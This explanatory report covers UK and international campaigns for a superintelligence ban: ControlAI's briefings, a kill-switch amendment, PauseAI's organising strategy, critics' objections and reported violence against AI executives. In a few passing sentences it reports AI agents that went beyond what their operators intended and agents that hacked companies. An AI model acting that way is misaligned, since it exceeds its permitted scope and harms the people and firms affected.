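The UK statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The third says the UK can get the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

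Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without departing from party policy. The statement does not mention a ban, though García Martínez says the conversations moved on to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. A signature is therefore evidence that a lawmaker accepts the danger and wants regulation, but not that they would vote for any ban.

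When ControlAI first showed some MPs and their staff a text containing the word "extinction", they all predicted that nobody would sign it. The group kept the word, and the prediction was wrong. García Martínez had expected meetings to vary by party, but they varied more with a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on environmental problems. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now suggests next steps much earlier in the conversation.

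### How the list grew

García Martínez held more than 150 parliamentary meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, 126 with a parliamentarian present and 14 with staff only. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the unelected House of Lords 35%. Another 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

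The first signature was the hardest to get, because early supporters took a larger risk and couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the list grew in proportion to the number of briefings. García Martínez reports that each signature took less effort after that. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more voters wrote to their MPs, although lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures directly to those emails. Events outside Parliament also helped, especially a scandal over sexualised deepfakes.

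The published totals fit only part of this account. The list passed 100 names in December 2025 and stood at 125 on 5 May 2026. The latest published count, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), was still "more than 125" on 30 July. The list grew by about eight names a month in the first year of systematic briefing and five a month in the next five months. Growth may well have sped up during 2025, but it did not keep accelerating. Staff may have been turning to amendments and bills, since Miotti had named 2026 as the year for concrete policy, or the most receptive lawmakers may already have signed.

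ControlAI's conversion rate is the share of politicians who signed after a meeting, among those who met and did not already support the campaign. It is about 48.5%. The figure excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. It also excludes those who never replied or who declined to meet, and they are probably harder to persuade, so the rate does not show that briefing all of Parliament would win over half of it.

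### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed of recruitment, and that it had used fewer resources and started with fewer advantages. They recommend that donors give it more money. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include some of ControlAI's staff. They also took some of their data from ControlAI's reports and staff, and invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

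Zero Hour is the campaign they consider closest to ControlAI. It is a small organisation that asks parliamentarians to back a Climate and Nature Bill and relies on pressure from voters. Friends of the Earth ran a much larger campaign, the Big Ask. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, three and a half years after the launch. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union.

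The table uses the assessment's figures, except for the last two columns, which follow from them by division.

| Campaign | Signatures | Period | Parliamentary staff | All signers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246, including 192 MPs | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87, all MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 87 |
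| Big Ask | 412, all MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited twice as fast as Zero Hour if every signer counts equally, but the two campaigns are level if only MPs count, because 32 of ControlAI's signers sit in devolved legislatures and about 47 in the Lords. The assessment counts from December 2024, but García Martínez was already asking parliamentarians to support the statement that September. An earlier start date would lower ControlAI's pace to about 75 signers a year, still well ahead of Zero Hour's.

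The signatures also mean different things. MPs in the Big Ask signed an early day motion, which records an opinion and rarely leads to a debate. The authors rate this as a smaller commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. They rate ControlAI's request as "high", and give public support for specific legislation as an example of that level. Zero Hour's supporters back a specific bill, but ControlAI's statement does not name one.

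ControlAI's strongest claim in the comparison is that its issue was new. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, whereas Zero Hour launched after Parliament had adopted a net-zero target. But novelty may also have helped ControlAI, since no party had yet told its MPs to oppose the idea. In the table, the Big Ask is the clearest case of a campaign getting the law it asked for. It used mass letter-writing and a broad coalition, and had several times as many parliamentary staff as ControlAI.

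### Backbenchers as secondary targets

In the UK, ministers decide most of what becomes law. A majority government controls most of the Commons timetable and can usually defeat amendments it opposes. The main target for a British ban is therefore the prime minister, but ControlAI has directed most of its UK effort at people who are not ministers.

AI companies have concentrated on ministers. In official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department alone held 314, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry groups combined had 28. lgonza and the co-author caution that the figures for industry and ControlAI are not directly comparable,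 because ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. ControlAI reports that it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, can be secondary targets because a prime minister needs their votes and can lose office without their support. They can also table amendments, introduce bills and question ministers in public. But the campaign needs power over backbenchers too, and ControlAI has mostly offered them arguments. Critics who favour organising reply that briefings fail without pressure from voters.

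A signature is most useful to a campaign when it leads the signer to do something awkward for ministers. On its own it creates no difficulty for the prime minister, because the signer can still vote with the government every time. Only about 46 of the 125 signers could vote in the 650-member Commons. Peers have some power over ministers because they can amend bills and delay most of them, but members of the devolved legislatures have no vote at Westminster.

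Signers may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Those aims are compatible, but a group that wants to slow AI development could disagree with some of its own signers when the government proposes to spend the money.

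### The amendment and the bill

The list did produce parliamentary action. In January 2026 peers raised superintelligence in two debates, one specifically about an international moratorium. On 8 January one peer asked the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). When the subject came up again on 26 January, the government replied that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

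In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have let a cabinet minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as when an AI system was likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, NC12 could have produced the first legal definition of superintelligence.

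NC12 seems to have got no further. The Commons had made no decision on it by 3 June, and finished its work on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that an amendment asking for a strategy on foreign technology lost that day by 255 votes to 77. The margin was discouraging for anyone without ministers' support. The bill then went to the Lords. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers were still calling for an AI "kill switch" in September, which suggests that the bill had left the Commons without one.

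Sobel went much further in his next attempt, a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which he introduced on 8 September. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or evade human authorities. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel argued in the Commons that a country with such a system in its data centres would not be truly sovereign.

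Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter asking him to back the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also wanted him to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signers endorsed a specific bill that the government had already declined to support.

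*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government called the bill the wrong approach but was exploring narrower measures. One signatory, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, asked in writing what talks ministers were holding with other countries about superintelligence. The reply, published in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), described existing cooperation on testing and security but did not use the word "superintelligence".

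Private members' bills, which individual members introduce without the government, very rarely become law. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Such debates put an issue on the record but do not change the law.

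### What moved the prime minister

The government's position shifted during the autumn. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October ministers tabled their own AI amendment to the cyber bill, intended to help them find out how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

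On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The government offered companies help with testing and asked them to be transparent, but it did not announce a ban or promise the binding regulation that the statement calls for. The cyber bill had still not become law.

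In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the committee member Liam Byrne (2026), the prime minister attributes his announcement to the government's AI Security Institute, conversations with the leading AI companies and talks with other leaders. The institute had just written to warn that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and Burnham had spoken that weekend to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind. The announcement could nonetheless look like a result of the briefings, because ControlAI's supporters had been asking for an international agreement and for action at the G20.

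Events had also contributed. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself. In November, a cyberattack hit the welfare department, and Burnham linked it to AI tools.

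Burnham's explanation doesn't rule out pressure from Parliament, because a prime minister has good reason to credit experts and other leaders rather than backbenchers. Byrne, who chairs a committee that had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, pointed out that the four principles echoed it. The briefings may also have mattered by preparing lawmakers. When the incidents came, ControlAI had a bill ready, an MP willing to introduce it, and dozens of colleagues willing to endorse it within days. Even so, a campaign drawing a power map of the British government after November 2026 would have to place the institute's scientists and the heads of the AI companies closer to the prime minister than the 125 signers.

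For an international ban, the prime minister is also only a secondary target, because Britain can host the talks but cannot make the United States or China agree. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has taken the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliament then held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence, and Miotti credits the group's work for them. He and a colleague testified, along with researchers and campaigners from other organisations. Hearings put the argument in front of many lawmakers at once, but they are an early step in the funnel.

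In the United States, staff equivalent to about 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Most of these briefings were therefore with aides, whereas in Britain nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with the parliamentarian in person. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Pinsent Masons had judged Sanders's plan unlikely to get far because it conflicted with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republicans who controlled Congress.

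## The view that a constituency must be organised first

A lawmaker can leave a briefing convinced that superintelligence is dangerous and still do nothing, because no voter will reward action and a rich industry will resent it. PauseAI, an international network of volunteers, thinks AI-safety campaigns have enough people briefing lawmakers but lack a constituency. In a June 2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its chief executive and a colleague (da Rui and Fournes) argue that strong laws will not pass until somebody has organised the people who want them. Political scientists described the underlying problem decades ago.

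### Why the public rarely organises itself

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act on an interest all their members share. A law that prevents a catastrophe protects everyone, including people who did nothing to get it passed. Each person therefore does better by leaving the work to others, even if everyone would rather do their share than go without the law.

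Suppose a safety law would be worth $10,000 to each of a country's 50 million people, and one hour of campaigning raises its chance of passing by one in ten million. The hour is worth a tenth of a cent to the person who gives it. Suppose also that a company would lose $500 million under the law. If $5 million of lobbying cuts the chance of passage by ten percentage points, the company saves $50 million on average. These figures are invented, but changing any of them tenfold would leave the company with a good reason to lobby and the citizen with almost none.

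For someone who counts everybody's benefit, the same hour is worth $50,000. That may be why so many early AI-safety campaigners came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Most people do not choose their causes that way. People not yet born have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, donate or march.

Olson saw a few ways to overcome this problem. An organisation can compel people to contribute, as some unions do, or offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance. A large group can also divide into small ones, where people know each other and notice who doesn't take part. PauseAI's local groups come closest to this last solution. One volunteer who commented on the June appeal first met other people worried about advanced AI at a PauseAI conference, and soon afterwards left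 a software job to volunteer full time.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, sorted policies by who gains and who pays in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's term | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Most people | Majoritarian politics | State pensions |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| A few | Most people | Client politics | A subsidy for one industry |
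| Most people | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Car-safety and pollution laws |

Laws on frontier AI mostly belong in the last row. Wilson thought such laws pass when a skilled campaigner mobilises a public that already half agrees, often after a scandal or disaster, and puts the industry on the defensive. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s without first building a mass membership. Wilson's account therefore supports PauseAI's view of the obstacle more than its proposed remedy. An organised constituency may matter more after a law has passed, when the public has lost interest but companies are still lobbying the regulator.

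### Who could be organised

Many people worry about AI, but few worry most about extinction. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. In the Seismic report, women were also more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

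The people who attend protests are not always those who worry most about AI. A March 2026 rally in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

For an organiser, dividing the public by attitude is more useful than dividing it by sex or age, because the attitude suggests what to do next. Da Rui and Fournes describe three groups without estimating their sizes:

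- Some people have not heard about the danger and need information.
- Others have heard, but think nobody can stop the race between AI companies. They need to see that action can work.
- A third group worries in private and keeps quiet, because its members assume that few people agree with them.

People in the third group are passive allies on the spectrum of allies, or potential members, and they mainly need other people to act with. A survey that measured the size of each group would show whether PauseAI should spend its next year explaining, encouraging or recruiting.

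An organiser using the strategy chart has to identify whose problem the campaign addresses, and some people already have an obvious problem with AI. Transformer lists first-generation graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that the people most affected will fight hardest. But superintelligence did not cause these people's problems, so an organiser would have to win something on the problem they do have, or persuade them that it and superintelligence are the same problem. Da Rui and Fournes point out that movements of people defending their own interests have usually done better than movements on behalf of others, and they expect the public to come to see AI catastrophe, including extinction, as a threat to themselves. Seismic's respondents did not yet see it that way in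 2025.

### PauseAI's case

PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, and eight MEPs attended. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes expand on this with an imagined briefing in Brussels. An expert from ControlAI gives an excellent presentation, and the politician more or less believes it but then goes back to the subjects that voters write to her about. If those voters had been writing about AI for six months, the same briefing would have given her something she was politically able to act on.

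Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares a politician to a fund manager. Clients forgive a manager for losing money when the whole market falls, but they leave if only their manager loses money. A politician who speaks early about extinction takes a similar risk by acting before her colleagues do. ControlAI tries to reduce that risk by publishing a list of politicians who have already spoken, whereas PauseAI wants to reduce it by organising voters.

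Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for a whole strategy, because a politician who would rather not act can always blame a lack of public support. A volunteer in Australia heard something similar from a politician's aide, who said at their first meeting that no voter had ever raised AI with the office. This at least shows that people who might act on a widespread worry can be unaware of it.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that political leaders take notice of a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment together. Worthiness means that its members look serious and respectable, unity means that they ask for the same thing, and commitment means that they make some sacrifice. Da Rui and Fournes use Tilly to answer the complaint that ordinary supporters write clumsy letters. They say experts can make the argument, while the letters show how many voters care and will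 remember.

Strengthening one of these signals can weaken another. PauseAI's online tool lets a supporter send a politician a personalised email in under a minute, and its French chapter estimates that people used it to send more than 1,000 emails during a campaign about jobs. A faster tool brings in more messages, but each one is weaker evidence of commitment. Twenty residents who ask for a meeting show more commitment per person, but they are much harder to find.

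PauseAI explains its place among other groups with a scheme by Bill Moyer, an American activist and trainer who thought lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens make the concern look normal. For AI, da Rui and Fournes count scientists and science communicators in this group. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI does. Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents organise the public, and PauseAI claims this role. It holds protests, as rebels do, but says it uses them to show how large and serious its constituency is. Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a rule of thumb, and it does not prove that a movement lacking one of the roles will fail.

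One of two objections in the comments on the appeal came from a commenter at CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, who pointed out that the US government had forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, but replied that another executive can undo such overnight decisions just as quickly. The controls on Fable were indeed short-lived. Fournes also argued, much as Olson's theory does, that diffuse interests need an organiser, whereas concentrated ones organise themselves.

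Another commenter asked how voters in Britain or France could bring about a treaty that depends on the United States and China. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia in June, and PauseAI US has its own leadership and approach. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers pushed for it than if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that a country on good terms with both powers can put pressure on both.

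A second route, through the chip supply chain, gives smaller countries more weight. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* notes that nearly all the chips used to train AI come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. A halt at any of the three would halt the industry. ASML is Dutch and needs its government's permission for many exports, so Dutch voters have some power over a person who could grant part of what PauseAI wants. An organised constituency of a few thousand might be worth more in the Netherlands than in a larger country with no such company.

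### Testing the growth assumptions

PauseAI reported spending less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year, across more than 15 countries. Around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The French chapter had more than 100 paying members and paid staff, and had started ten local groups since December. The German chapter had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a statement. The British chapter had organised an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind that about 60 politicians signed.

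Much of this record consists of meetings with politicians and signatures from prominent people, which briefing groups also produce. Da Rui and Fournes give no case in which organised voters changed how a politician voted, although their strategy depends on organised voters doing so. The organisation was also close to running out of money, with funds to last until October 2026. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow, or $3.5 million to expand on every front. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

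Under the plan for growth, each organiser trains others, who then train more. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of people who applied to join Freedom Summer. All the applicants already believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in their organising experience and their ties to other participants. If the same is true of AI protests, friends will recruit more marchers than advertisements will.

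Britain has the best figures for checking this. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came to the first PauseAI UK protest in 2023. About 300 joined a march that PauseAI organised with other groups in February 2026. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that about 1,000 marched to Downing Street on 21 November. PauseAI UK had estimated early in the year that attendance doubled roughly every seven months. Between the February and November marches it grew faster, doubling about every 5.2 months. The table projects attendance from November's 1,000 at each rate.

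| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3,300 | 5,000 |
| After two years | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| After three years | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| One million marchers | September 2032 | Early 2031 |

Da Rui and Fournes want to reach a critical mass in two to three years. At these rates, a march would by then draw between 11,000 and 120,000 people, or between 17 and about 185 for each of the 650 districts that elect an MP. Seventeen voters can get a meeting with their MP, but they are too few to unseat many MPs. Volunteers are scarcer than marchers. PauseAI UK hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers and had about 100 who turned up fairly reliably in early 2026. Reaching that goal would take between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years at the seven-month rate.

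Support probably grows in sudden jumps rather than along a curve. Foot reported that in September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, after news of AI agents that had hacked companies and a widely reported warning that AI might cause human extinction by 2030. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said that everything had changed in a week. Da Rui and Fournes want to be ready for such a moment, when an event brings in far more people than a movement could recruit. The surge also fits Wilson's account of how crises help campaigners.

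Most of the new supporters did not become marchers. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of them came in November, even if everyone on the march was new. The surge also did not reach everywhere. About two dozen people attended a San Francisco rally that same month, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), although a Thursday morning is a bad time to draw a crowd. So an event can quickly multiply the names on a list, but persuading those people to give up a Saturday still takes slow work by local groups.

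### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks nobody should build such a movement. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) advises funders and credible organisations to stay away from the attempt and to support narrow groups that have their own concerns. Da Rui and Fournes were not replying to Leicht, but their plans for avoiding failure address most of the same issues.

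Leicht first argues that useful policy changes quickly. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around a rule based on a fixed amount of computing power, would now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can drop a demand when the technology changes, while members of a movement tend to see this as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no such measure for the risk of extinction. Leicht thinks the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union worked because it united very different people behind a single policy, and that AI safety has no goal as large and fixed.

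PauseAI answers that a pause is that goal. Fournes argues that a movement needs one simple demand, and that a precise one is also harder for outsiders to twist. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument, and say they would back a better one if it appeared. These positions are hard to reconcile, because supporters who joined for a pause would have to accept the change. A fixed demand also doesn't answer Leicht's further point that politicians will mostly face smaller measures, such as a duty to publish safety plans, and need to know whether voters who want a pause would thank them for those.

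The next objection is that other causes could take over an AI-safety movement, especially in a populist election year. Leicht expects a successful movement to draw on anger about jobs, the environment or big companies, because arguments about losing control of AI are complicated. PauseAI has tried to prevent such a takeover through its structure. National chapters run their own campaigns but must accept a common charter and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Local groups refer press requests upwards, and PauseAI stays out of party politics.

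These rules govern what chapters say but have less effect on why people join. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter responds by steering its meetings with politicians and journalists back to extinction. In London, an attendee of the February march complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. Both accounts describe the pressure that Leicht predicted, though neither shows that other causes have taken over the organisation.

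Leicht also worries that organised support looks manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the opposition came from ordinary people, and that the proposal's supporters could have discredited this opposition if AI-safety donors had paid to stir it up. On this view, a politician cares about 5,000 activists as a sign of what many other people think, rather than for their own votes, and they stop being a sign once it emerges that someone recruited them.

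Da Rui and Fournes have no direct answer to this accusation. Their accounts offer a partial one, since $200,000 a year across 15 countries could hardly buy a movement, and most of the work is unpaid. But they are asking the AI-safety community for up to $3.5 million a year, partly to pay for campaigns, and Leicht says officials already watch that community's funding. The more of that money PauseAI accepts, the easier the accusation is to make. Membership fees like those in France would be a better defence, because officials can check that the members exist and pay.

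Leicht's last objection is guilt by association. Few people outside the field can tell one AI-safety organisation from another, so any protester's extreme behaviour could discredit the experts who brief officials. PauseAI forbids violence and lawbreaking, publicly breaks with anyone who advocates violence, and refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence.

### What experiments show about radical flanks

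Radicals can raise or lower support for moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The sociologist Brent Simpson and the psychologists Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and about another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

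In these experiments, support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates looked more reasonable by contrast, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims alone did not produce the effect. PauseAI combines a far-reaching demand with orderly marches, so the experiments offer little support for some activists' hope that asking for a pause will make a modest transparency law look moderate.

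In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Simpson, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The protests may not explain all of the rise, because the study had no comparison group that missed them and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the time.

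Both results are about public opinion, which may differ from what a minister does. They also come from settings where people could easily tell the groups apart, because the researchers named them in the experiments and Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for half a century. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people can easily tell them apart, but doubts that people can do so in AI safety.

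Da Rui and Fournes open by saying that PauseAI US is a separate organisation, but several commenters replied that the public will never notice the distinction. One said that Elmore had repeatedly attacked people in AI safety online and that PauseAI had refused to object. PauseAI US staff defended Elmore for confronting people who take jobs at AI companies. If insiders argue over where one organisation ends and the other begins, a busy legislator will probably not try to work it out. The experiments therefore give moderate groups a practical reason to choose distinct names and funders, but they do not resolve Leicht's worry about groups that share them.

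### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had reportedly made. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence.

Somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Moreno-Gama had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house. They reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued.

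Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

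Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all "violence, intimidation and harassment". It followed its rule about breaking with violent people, but only after the attack, and no code of conduct can control everyone who reads a public forum. Many people with no ties to AI safety cheered the attack on social media, which is a problem for a movement that wants to recruit the angry public and keep its reputation for good sense.

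People have also lost jobs over things they said. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

Leicht's supporters can point to those 34 messages as the kind of link that opponents will use against every AI-safety group. Transformer argues instead that organising gives frightened people something peaceful to do, and notes that decades of climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. There have been too few incidents to tell which view is right. In Britain, at least, the cause still had public support after the attack. More than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence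 five months later, and PauseAI held its largest march in November.

The CeSIA commenter thinks some public movement about AI will form whatever AI-safety groups decide. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that two other groups, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, led hundreds of people through London on 5 December behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. A donor who took Leicht's advice and stopped funding PauseAI could still be confused with protesters, and would have less say over what they asked for.

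## The view that AI-safety groups should ally with people who have other concerns

A large trade union can email more people than PauseAI has ever brought to a march. Unions, churches and parents' groups have already overcome the collective-action problem that Olson described, at least for their own causes, and some of them want the same things from AI companies as AI-safety groups do. People who favour alliances conclude that a safety campaign should shift some of its time from recruiting people who share its fears to finding organisations that make the same demands.

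Allies can support the same demand for different reasons. A mother whose child was harmed after talking to a chatbot wants to sue the company. A researcher who fears that people will lose control of AI wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, so that they take more care. A liability law would help both, and neither has to accept the other's view of AI. But each decides separately what to settle for. If legislators offer a law that covers only children's chatbots, the mother may reasonably accept it, and the researcher then loses a powerful ally.

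### Who the allies might be

Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides the people shaping American AI politics into six factions:

- The Tech Right, which includes prominent venture capitalists, wants one federal law to override the states.
- AI Safety wants binding rules for frontier AI companies because advanced AI could be catastrophic.
- AI Ethics is concerned with bias and discrimination.
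- AI Populists, mostly on the left, care less about the technology than about who controls it.
- MAGA Populists belong to President Trump's political base but distrust large technology companies.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

These factions often use the same word for different things. In the September edition of the guide, Gage explains that the AI Safety faction uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, AI Ethics uses it to mean preventing discrimination, and conservatives use it to mean protecting children. Two factions can therefore both support "an AI safety bill" while having different bills in mind.

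A campaign looking for allies needs to consider groups smaller than factions. The table lists the main candidates, based on Gage's guide and positions the groups took in 2025 and 2026.

| Group | What it wants | What it shares with AI-safety groups | Where it parts company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Secure jobs; consent and pay when companies train AI on members' work | Support for state AI laws, including SB 53 | Building unions want the jobs that data centres bring |
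| Parents and child-safety groups | Chatbots that do not harm children | Making companies answer for harm | May settle for a law that protects only children |
| Artists and musicians | Control over their work, voices and likenesses | Support for state AI laws | May settle for copyright and likeness rules |
| Evangelical Christians | Respect for the special place of human beings | Unease about AI that surpasses people | Some want AI to advance faster, if responsibly |
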